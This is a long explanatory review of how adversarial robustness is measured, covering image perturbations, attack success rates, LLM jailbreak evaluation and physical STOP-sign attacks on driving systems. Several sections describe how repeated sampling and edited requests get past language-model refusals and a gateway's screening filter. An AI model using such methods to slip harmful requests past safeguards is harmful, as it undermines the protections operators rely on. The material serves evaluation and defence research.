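# Measuring adversarial robustness in decision-making systems: task-specific metrics and the cost to clean performance

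## Attacks, clean performance and systems that make decisions

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep doing its task when someone deliberately tampers with its input. Researchers developed most of the vocabulary for measuring it on image classifiers, which label pictures. Many of the systems that now need protection do more than label their inputs. A driving program steers based on camera images, a controller adjusts power grid settings based on sensor readings, and a language model with access to software tools may make a bank transfer in response to an email. Errors in these decision-making systems matter because of their consequences, and counting the errors gives only a rough idea of those consequences.

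The two main questions in this subject are what a tester should measure, if not the number of errors, and how much clean performance to give up for robustness. Clean performance is how well a system does its task when nobody attacks it, and defences against attack often lower it.

### Perturbations, threat models and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker chooses to make a model err. The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" and shifted its pixels by an amount too small to see. GoogLeNet then labelled it "gibbon", according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

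To choose the direction of each shift, they computed the gradient of the training loss J, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For every pixel, the gradient shows whether a higher value would raise the loss or reduce it. Each pixel then moves by the same step ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The step was 0.007 on the model's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store.

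Such a small step can do damage because a picture has so many pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. Shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. Each shift stays invisible, but the total grows with n, and a 200-by-200-pixel colour picture has 120,000 values. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum.

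Real networks are not linear, and it is still unclear how well this explanation applies to them. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three sets of pictures, each at four resolutions. The networks generally failed with less distortion per pixel on larger pictures, which fits the explanation. But the study does not establish whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

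A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the panda case, the attacker's goal is to produce any wrong label. The attack is "white-box" because the attacker knows the whole model, which is necessary to compute the gradient. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and its general form is D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′.

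The threat model depends on the task. Someone trying to get malware past a detector needs only one kind of error, a malicious program classified as harmless, and can change the program as much as they like as long as it still works. A per-pixel budget is a convention of image research. Carlini and colleagues call such budgets "highly limited" but defend them, arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

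### Clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and attack success rate

Take a test set of N pictures with known labels. Three fractions describe how a classifier fares on it:

- Clean accuracy is the share of all N pictures that the model labels correctly without an attack.
- The attack success rate (ASR), in the version that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use, is the share of those initially correct pictures that the attack turns into errors.
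- Adversarial accuracy is the share of all N pictures that the model still labels correctly under a stated attack.

From these definitions it follows that

adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and an attack flips 540 of those 900. Clean accuracy is 90%, attack success rate (ASR) is 60% and adversarial accuracy is 36%. A second model labels 600 correctly and the attack flips 240 of them, so its adversarial accuracy is also 36%, but its ASR is 40%. The second model is more robust by ASR, but the first is still the better choice for ordinary pictures. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses ASR for its comparisons because adversarial accuracy mixes robustness with clean accuracy. Studies differ in which inputs they count when calculating ASR, so it should be reported with its denominator.

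Measured adversarial accuracy also tends to be too high. A picture should count as correct only if no perturbation within the budget would fool the model, but checking this is NP-hard (no efficient method is known) even for a network with a single layer. Testers therefore run attacks and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that this gives only an upper bound, so a stronger attack lowers the reported figure even though the model has not changed. Testers usually use AutoAttack, an ensemble of strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with a budget of 8 out of 255 brightness steps per pixel. The defended models it compares have 82 to 94% clean accuracy and 27 to 64% adversarial accuracy.

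These measures suited image classification. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that the early problems were manageable because the attacker had a clear goal, the change had a simple numerical limit, the inputs were separate and the test set was fixed. A wrong label on one picture does not affect the next, and the benchmark counts every mistake equally, so an average over the test set captures everything the benchmark is meant to measure. Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models has lost these advantages, and that even deciding whether an attack succeeded now takes judgement.

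Terms vary by field. Papers also describe clean performance as "natural", "nominal", "standard" or "benign"; Rando and colleagues, for example, write of the "benign utility" of a defended language model. "Robust accuracy" is another name for adversarial accuracy. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) defines "natural robustness" as the ability to cope with ordinary corruptions when there is no attacker, such as the noise in a photograph taken in poor light. Despite the word "natural", this is unrelated to clean performance.

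### When outputs become actions

Once a system acts, some of its errors matter more than others. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* that overall accuracy suits uses in which errors can be treated roughly alike, but that in other uses a false alarm, for example, may matter far more than a miss. Driving benchmarks assign explicit penalties to errors. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe the scoring of Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The score is the percentage of a route that the car completes, multiplied by 0.50 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle and 0.70 for each red light it runs. These numbers are debatable, since the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is arguably too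 close to the penalty for running a red light. But a driving score needs some set of penalties, and even a plain error count implies one, in which every error is penalised equally.

Unlike a classifier's errors, a driving system's errors can also change what it sees next. A car that drifts slightly to the left sees a slightly different road a moment later, and may then steer back or drift further. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on driving models, restates the familiar problem that when models learn by imitating human drivers, their errors compound once they reach situations the drivers were never in. A standard remedy is to add demonstrations of recovering from such situations. The harm done by a single corrupted camera frame therefore depends on whether the system has learned to recover, which tests of single frames cannot show.

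The model under attack is usually one of several components, and the others may prevent its error from affecting how the car drives. For example, if the model misses a pedestrian, the car may still brake because a tracker kept the pedestrian's position from the previous frame or because the brake relies on radar.

How much clean performance to give up for protection also depends on how serious an error under attack would be. Carlini and colleagues argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where an attack is very unlikely and the resulting error would be minor. They also suspect that real adversaries have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Attacks on these cars may therefore be very unlikely, but the resulting errors could plainly be serious, so some loss of clean accuracy may still be justified.

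### States, policies and returns

The Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of acting over time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, write it as (S, A, R, p, γ). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, a single number. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future.

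A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The return is the total discounted reward that it collects along the way,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and training looks for a policy with the highest expected return.

The return reflects how much harm a wrong action does, while an error count does not. In a toy driving task, a car receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on the road and nothing after a crash, with γ = 0.99. A policy that never crashes collects 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If an attacker gets it to steer into a wall after ten steps, it collects about 9.6, so one wrong action reduces the return by about 90%. The same wrong action on a wide empty road, where the policy steers back at the next step, doesn't reduce the return, although the error count is one in both cases.

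In practice, an agent seldom has direct access to the state. It has to work from observations that the environment sends back (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), and many attacks target these observations. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. If the reading is wrong, the policy acts on the false position while the car remains in the true one, and the car may drive into a wall. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) surveys attacks on learned policies and lists smart grids, traffic control and autonomous vehicles among the uses at risk.

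The return reflects only what the designer chose to include in the reward function R. If R doesn't penalize near misses, an attack that causes a hundred of them won't change the return.

### Closed-loop tests and recorded data

The direct way to measure a policy's return is to let it act in a closed-loop test, where its actions change what it observes next. An open-loop test uses recorded data instead. The tester feeds the system a stretch of a logged drive and compares the path it proposes with the path the human driver took. The proposed path doesn't affect what the system is shown next. Such tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also notes that many open-loop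 measures penalise valid alternatives. For example, a car that passes a parked van safely but later than the human driver did would lose marks.

Wang and colleagues collected published results for driving systems that had undergone both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven systems, distance from the human path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, where −1 would be perfect agreement. Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate relation (p = 0.43), but UniAD stayed closest to the human path and had the second-lowest driving score. A composite open-loop score that also includes collisions, departures from the drivable area and progress along the route tracked the driving score much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

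Some rankings reversed even with the composite score. SafeDrive had the best collision record of the eight systems on recorded data but came fifth in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because two of the systems that overtook SafeDrive had made less progress on the recorded data, and the scoring rules Wang and colleagues chose exclude minimum-speed penalties from the driving score. None of these tests involved an attacker, so they measure only clean performance, but they suggest that a tester with only recorded data may misjudge even that.

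Closed-loop testing takes hours of computing per model, and its results vary from run to run. Some tests are only partly closed-loop. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from real traffic recordings, the simulator renders the car's view from wherever it has driven, but the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and do not react to the car, even when an attack makes it swerve.

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier open-loop result that is the most troubling one for work on attacks. A small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop scores of its day on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. Because the network received no images of the road, no attack on the cameras could have lowered its score.

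## What an attack success rate measures

Testers calculate an attack success rate (ASR) from a limited set of attacks on one version of a system, then often use it to support a wider claim, such as that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this step to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% of those on the old drug. Anyone who concludes that the new drug is better is using these percentages to estimate survival rates in a larger population, including future patients, and assuming that three-year survival is the right outcome to compare. An ASR is also an estimate, but studies often don't make clear what it estimates.

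Most of the evidence on this problem comes from jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. A human or an automated judge reads each response and decides whether the attack succeeded.

### Criteria, goals, conditions and aggregation

In the framework that Chouldechova and colleagues propose, four choices determine what an ASR estimates:

- The success criterion defines which responses count as a success for the attacker.
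- The goal distribution is the population of things attackers might ask for, and the test requests are a sample from it.
- The conditions cover the attacker's knowledge, resources and constraints.
- The aggregation rule turns the results of several attempts at one goal into a single verdict.

Together these choices define a probability α that an attack on a randomly drawn goal succeeds. A comparison of two ASRs is meaningful if the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR accurately estimates its own α (measurement validity). A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail the first requirement, however many patients it enrolled. Confidence intervals don't help with either requirement, because they only account for random sampling error.

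A precise success criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A tester could measure this perfectly, but it has nothing to do with safety.

Poorly chosen goals can inflate an ASR. In a large evaluation, Chu and colleagues used 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of major AI providers. Models complied with 31 to 52% of them without any attack, but the requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, much of which may reflect models answering questions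 they were allowed to answer.

Differences in how hard the requests are can also distort comparisons between categories. If the requests about crime are harder to get past a model than the requests about adult content, the model will seem better protected against crime even if its safeguards are equally good in both areas. Studies in other fields may count different units, such as single camera frames for driving or attacker-planted instructions for tool-using agents.

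### Repeated tries

Suppose one try at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

A goal that succeeds 1% of the time in one try therefore succeeds about 98% of the time in 392 tries.

Huang and colleagues tested their jailbreaking method against an established one on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and reported attack success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the established one. For each request, their method generated 392 responses and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established method generated only one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single response does. The new method may still be better,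 but we can't tell from these two numbers. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of tries.

They also checked how well repetition works without an attack method. They sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, unaltered, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with its output randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, the judge flagged at least one response as a success. The best of the 17 methods that Chu and colleagues had tested, also with about 50 tries, reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is only approximate. Many of the requests were also fairly innocent, so the 83% is poor evidence that the model is dangerous. But the 17 methods were tested on the same requests, so a method that can't clearly beat plain repetition hasn't been shown to add anything.

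How quickly the ASR grows with more tries depends on how the chance of success is spread across requests. Suppose two systems both have an ASR of 10% with one try. In the first, every request has a 10% chance of success on each try. In the second, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. After 50 tries, the first system's ASR is above 99%, while the second's is still 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they made the output of Llama 2 13B more random. The single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest randomness settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries climbed, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

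Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N they derive

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − C · N^(−b),

where C and b depend on the shape of the curve. A small b means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, so the rate grows slowly. With b = 0.4, for example, ten times as many tries cut the share of requests that still resist to about 40% of what it was. An ASR of 40% at 100 tries would become 76% at 1,000.

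Because b differs between attacks, their ranking can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack was less successful than another with a single try but had overtaken it by 15 tries. They also used 100 tries per request to predict the ASR at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (their introduction gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The model's predicted ASR always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows, so it can't represent a request that the system will never grant.

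The label "Top-1" can mislead because papers define it differently. Some use it for the share of goals on which at least one of several attacks works, and others for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. If one attack works on only half of the goals and another works only on the other half, the "Top-1" ASR is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

### Errors by the judge

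Reading thousands of responses is expensive, so testers usually leave the judging to another language model, which makes mistakes. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags as successes. In a test with one try per goal, a share α of the attacks really succeed and the judge flags TPR of those. The remaining 1 − α fail, and it flags FPR of those. The expected ASR is therefore

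E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how a judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But suppose it is lenient towards the attacker on system X, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, and stricter on system Y, with 0.76 and 0.16. Then

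X: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60
Y: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

and X looks 14 points more vulnerable. A tester who knows both error rates can undo the damage by solving for α, which gives (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), or 0.5 in both cases. This requires human labels for each system separately. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies report the judge's accuracy for each target system and each attack method, and observe that they rarely do.

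The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. In results by Andriushchenko and colleagues, an attack had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge built on ChatGPT.

Repeated tries increase the effect of a judge's false positives. If a model never produces a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random, 392 tries will produce an apparent attack success rate of about 98%.

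*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open models under five attack methods. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four automated judges averaged less than 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On unaltered requests, one of these judges correctly classified 45% of the responses from one model and 58% from another. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported attack success rate ranked last after a correction for false positives.

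These results don't show that judges have near-chance accuracy overall, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore contains the doubtful cases but not the plain refusals, which are most of what attacks produce and which judges mostly get right. Still, the doubtful cases determine the ASR when a single flagged response is enough to count as a success. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar check, in which two people graded 400 flagged responses. Correcting for false positives lowered the ASR considerably in some settings, but repeated tries remained far more successful than single ones. Judge errors therefore seem to explain only part of the growth in ASR with repetition.

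### Clean errors and the denominator

When a task has known correct answers, as in image classification, the tester can do without a judge. ASR then usually leaves out the answers that were wrong before the attack, so a model can improve its ASR by getting the vulnerable questions wrong from the start. Take two models and 100 questions:

| | Right without attack | Lost to the attack | Right under attack | ASR |
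|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 38 | 57 | 40% |
| Model B | 60 | 12 | 48 | 20% |

Model B has half the ASR of model A, but it answers fewer questions correctly both with and without an attack, so model A is the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers.

Filters for harmful requests have a similar problem, since a filter that blocked every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) compared several such filters, including Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns decisions instead of text. The study counted an attack only if the filter had been right without it. Jev's strict reading of each question made its blocks hard to undo, but also led it to flag harmless borderline requests. An ASR for undone blocks doesn't include those false flags.

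### Decisions that a service carries out

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and similar models as parts of automated services. Such a model receives content and a question, and returns a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale. When it returns an option or a level, it also gives a confidence. A service can carry out confident decisions automatically and send the others to a person. An outsider who wrote some of the content, such as a note attached to an insurance claim, may be able to change what the service does.

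The benchmark has 862 questions and twelve attack methods. Hu and colleagues' rule for which questions count is stricter than most:

- Jev has to answer the unaltered question correctly twice before the attack begins, and at least two times out of three during the evaluation.
- A review by language models has to find that the correct answer is still the same after the attacker's edit. This left 5,586 of 7,802 edited questions.
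- The attack succeeds if at least two of three answers to the edited question are wrong.

They also measured how often Jev gets such a question wrong when nothing has changed. This "noise floor" was 0.17%, or 4 wrong answers in 2,388.

The attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's eligible decisions, but other ways of counting give very different figures for the same experiment. The attack success rate is 55.1% before the review removes edits that changed the correct answer, and 32.3% if every removed edit counts as a failed attack. The 46.3% is also an average over methods whose individual rates range from 2.4% to 92.0%. At least one method worked on 91.5% of the questions Jev had answered correctly, which is the more relevant figure for an attacker who can try them all. The rate also depends on the attacker's effort. On a sample of 465 question-and-method pairs, the attacker's first proposal succeeded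 13.1% of the time and a full search 43.2%.

Hu and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.8%, which slightly understates the drop. The 92.9% covers all questions, but the 53.8% leaves out those that Jev got wrong before any attack. If the edited versions of those questions count as wrong too, accuracy under attack is about 49%.

Hu and colleagues simulated a service that acts on a model's answer only when confidence is at least 0.8, to find out what the errors would do to such a service. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and confidently without an attack, and measured coverage and selective risk under attack. Coverage is the share of attacked answers that still reach 0.8, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Their product is the share of attacked requests that end in a wrong automated action.

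Without an attack, Jev kept 99.4% of these answers above the threshold, and none of them were wrong. Under attack, coverage fell to 58.7%, and people had to handle the other 41.3% of requests. Selective risk rose to 23.5%, so 13.8% of all attacked requests led to a wrong action. A threshold of 0.99 reduced selective risk to 7.9%, but it also reduced coverage to 37.7%.

Eight openly available models received the edits that had been developed against Jev, without a new search. Their ASRs are therefore lower bounds, and comparing them with Jev's 46.3% would be another mismatch of conditions. They can be compared with each other more fairly. Four of them show how far the measures diverge (all figures in %):

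| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong automated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jevhome-E | 48.5 | 36.1 | 34.0 | 54.5 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| CLM v0.1 | 51.3 | 37.0 | 34.5 | 77.6 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| StartLux Instant | 90.4 | 55.8 | 39.4 | 70.7 | 25.3 | 17.9 |
| Kev-4B | 83.5 | 50.9 | 41.7 | 51.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

jevhome-E has the lowest ASR of all eight and is a real case of model B. StartLux Instant has a higher ASR but gets far more questions right in both conditions.

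Kev-4B and StartLux Instant have similar ASRs, but StartLux causes about seven times as many wrong actions. Kev's confidence tends to drop under attack, so the service passes its low-confidence answers to a person. If reviewers always decide correctly, Kev is the better choice for attacked requests whenever a wrong action costs more than about 1.3 times as much as a review. That is almost certainly true for payments but may not be for sorting support tickets.

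Coverage and selective risk leave out questions the model got wrong without an attack. Hu and colleagues set two example limits, at most 10% wrong actions and at least 60% automation. Of the eight models, only CLM v0.1 meets both, yet it answers barely half of the unaltered questions correctly. The measures also treat all wrong actions alike, whether the service approves a fraudulent transfer or misfiles a complaint.

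The benchmark's labels also call for caution. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer is Jev's own stable answer. Three language-model agents that were not shown the labels agreed with almost all of these answers, but using them probably still raises Jev's measured clean accuracy. The review of the edits is less reliable. When another language model labelled 52 edits from successful attacks, it agreed with the review in only 65 to 75% of cases, depending on the stage of review. Some edits counted as successes may therefore have changed the correct answer.

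### Existence proofs and fixed protocols

ASR can still show that a weakness exists, since one confirmed success proves it whatever the denominator. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this "existence proof" use of attacks from their criticism. Hu and colleagues give an example involving Agentgateway, an open-source program that passes users' requests on to language models and can use Jev to screen them. The gateway rejected a known jailbreak request in all three trials, then let an edited version through in all three. That is enough reason for someone running the gateway to start looking for a fix.

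Finding no successful attacks proves much less than finding one. If 300 independent attempts at a goal all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker who can try hundreds of times would probably succeed.

Researchers can also use ASR to compare two systems if the goals, conditions, number of tries and scoring are the same for both. Hu and colleagues compared two versions of the model decider-2b, one of which had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. They used the 4,380 edited questions that were eligible for both versions, so differences in clean accuracy could not affect the denominator, and they scored answers against fixed labels without a judge. Both versions had an ASR of 45.7%, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.5 to 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the extra training made no difference to robustness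 against these edits. An attacker who searched for new edits against each version might still find one easier to fool.

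## From perception errors to driving failures

An attack success rate (ASR) measured only on a self-driving car's camera model does not show whether the car would make a driving error. Detectors miss objects even without an attack, so engineers built some of the car's other components to tolerate the detector's mistakes.

### From the camera to the wheels

A modular driving system is a chain of five parts:

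- The detector finds objects in each camera frame and marks each one with a box.
- The tracker links the boxes from successive frames into tracks, one per object, and estimates where each object is and how fast it is moving.
- The planner uses the tracks to choose a path and a speed.
- The controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.
- The vehicle carries out the commands as far as its weight, tyres and brakes allow, and its new position determines what the camera records next.

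The tracker filters out many brief detection errors. A typical tracker starts a track once the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes it once the detector has missed the object in R consecutive frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give these settings for three systems. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who compared open-loop and closed-loop scores.) Baidu's driving system Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, the open-source system Autoware.AI uses 3 and 5, and a research tracker uses 4 and 40. At 20 camera frames per second, the research tracker would keep tracking a STOP sign through almost two seconds of missed detections.

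Other errors come too early to matter. If a car needs 15 m to stop, its detector can miss a sign at 60 m without consequence, provided it detects the sign in time to stop.

The same components can also make an error worse. Four frames with a false object are enough to start a track in the research tracker, and the car may then brake for something that isn't there until 40 clear frames have passed. Small position errors can also grow, because a tracker estimates speed from successive positions. Suppose an attack shifts the box around another car by 0.2 m between two frames that are 0.1 seconds apart. The raw speed estimate is then wrong by 2 m/s, and a planner that projects the car's motion three seconds ahead would misplace it by 6 m. Trackers smooth their estimates, which removes most of the error from a single shift but much less if the box shifts the same way in every frame.

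### STOP signs that detectors miss

Printed patterns that make a detector miss a STOP sign are the most studied attack of this kind. Wang and colleagues tested whether these patterns would make a car run the sign. They chose the most effective published attack for each of four detectors and a second attack for one of them, which gave five attack-detector pairs. The original researchers did not supply their code, so the team rebuilt two of the attacks and used sign images from the inventors of the third.

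The test had three steps:

1. The team printed full-size signs with the patterns, stood them at the roadside and filmed them from the position of an approaching car. They divided the approach, from 45 m to 4 m, into nine stretches and measured how often the detector found the sign in each.
2. In a driving simulator, they deleted the STOP sign from the detector's output at random, frame by frame, with the probability they had measured for that distance.
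3. The rest of the system (a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers) drove the simulated car. Each pair had ten runs from different starting positions at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual range for roads with STOP signs.

The attack success rate of the five pairs ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but there were no violations in 150 runs. A violation meant the car passed the stop line.

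The ASR here is the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over the nine stretches. The stretches matter more than the average. This table gives the miss rates (in %) for two of the pairs, RP2 against the detector YOLO v2 and FTE against the newer YOLO v5, next to those for an unaltered sign:

| Distance to the sign | YOLO v2, unaltered | YOLO v2, RP2 | YOLO v5, unaltered | YOLO v5, FTE |
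|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0 | 41.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 5–10 m | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–15 m | 28.7 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 15–20 m | 68.7 | 65.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 20–25 m | 100 | 99.9 | 1.3 | 11.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 10.6 | 51.6 |
| 30–35 m | 100 | 100 | 47.7 | 96.1 |
| 35–40 m | 100 | 100 | 74.7 | 100 |
| 40–45 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 66.4 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 41.0 |

The highest ASR in the study, 71.2%, is weak evidence that the attack works. YOLO v2 can't detect even a plain STOP sign beyond 20 m, so an unaltered sign scores 66.4% by the same calculation. The pattern added about five points, and between 10 and 20 m the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one.

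The camera's path also affects the result. Earlier studies had moved the camera straight towards the sign. When Wang and colleagues copied the original set-up for RP2, the detector missed the sign in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet (about 9 m), close to the 63.5% originally reported. With the camera at a car's position in the lane, the miss rate between 5 and 10 m was 10%.

### Braking distance

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

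d = v² / 2a

to stop. At 6 m/s², which is hard braking, d is about 10 m from 25 mph, 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. If the tracker holds a track of the sign when the car reaches this distance, the planner stops the car in time. Whatever the detector misses after that point hardly matters, as long as the track survives.

FTE hides the sign from YOLO v5 almost completely beyond 30 m, but a car doing 35 mph doesn't have to brake until about 20 m. Between 25 and 20 m, the detector still finds the sign in 88% of frames. Four detections in a row are enough to start a track, so the car stops.

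The zeros are less certain for YOLO v2. At 35 mph, a car using it would have to start braking at a distance where the detector can barely find a plain sign, so one would expect violations even without an attack, but one table in the paper shows none at any speed. A later table contradicts this by leaving out 30 and 35 mph for YOLO v2, since the paper says it includes only speeds at which the unattacked car never violated the stop line. The later table has six settings for the three attacks it covers: one for YOLO v2, two for YOLO v3 and three for YOLO v5. Ten runs are also a small sample, since zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence).

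### Random misses and other limits of the test

Deleting detections independently in each frame makes long gaps rare. If the detector misses the sign in 70% of frames, the probability of 20 misses in a row is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. Real misses may come in runs, because successive frames show the same pattern in the same light from nearly the same angle. Suppose the average miss rate is still 70%, but 95% of misses are followed by another. The probability is then 0.7 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.26, more than 300 times as high. The simulation could therefore have made the attacks look weaker than they are. Averaging the miss rates discarded the order of the misses, which the team's videos had recorded.

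But this flaw probably didn't produce the zeros. In the six settings of the later table, the detector found the sign in at least 76% of frames during the last 5 m before the car had to brake, and in most settings it found the sign in 87% or more. With so few misses over that distance, their order can't make much difference.

The braking rate matters more. When Wang and colleagues repeated the 35 mph test against YOLO v5 with the same FTE sign but gentler braking, at 3.4 m/s², there were violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking, there were no violations under any of the three tracker settings. The formula explains the difference, because the car needs 36 m to stop at 3.4 m/s², and at that distance the attack hides the sign in nearly every frame. Some of these violations may not be due to the attack, because YOLO v5 finds a plain sign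 in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m, and the paper reports no unattacked runs with gentle braking.

The result for STOP signs also doesn't carry over to other objects. The team tested an existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians, adding it digitally to recorded videos. Although the pattern wasn't designed to attack a whole driving system, the simulated cars hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 0% at 25 mph with the two newer YOLO detectors to 100% at 30 and 35 mph with YOLO v2.

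Wang and colleagues' STOP-sign attacks, designed with the whole system in mind, did cause violations. Across the six settings, the violation rate ranged from 10% to 100% and averaged about 70%. The version for YOLO v5 had an ASR of 62%, lower than the 71% of the original RP2 attack on YOLO v2, but at 35 mph it caused a violation in every run. The two attacks target different detectors, so the comparison is rough, but ranking them by ASR alone would have put them in the wrong order.

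All of these experiments assume that the attacker knows the detector's internals, and the driving was simulated. The team left commercial systems such as Tesla's to later work.

### How often researchers tested the whole system

A 2017 paper claimed that there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection for self-driving cars, but within a year two other papers had demonstrated physical attacks on camera detectors. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, review this history and survey 53 papers on attacks and defences from 2017 to 2021. Some papers appear more than once, giving 63 entries. In 74.6% of the entries, researchers tested only the component. For camera object detection, the most studied target, researchers tested the whole system in only 7.4% of the entries.

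In comparable surveys of related security fields, all of the attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition had tested the complete system. Cost partly explains why fewer driving studies do so, since Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable test vehicle at about $250,000. It doesn't explain why so few researchers used simulators, although adapting one for attacks also takes considerable work.

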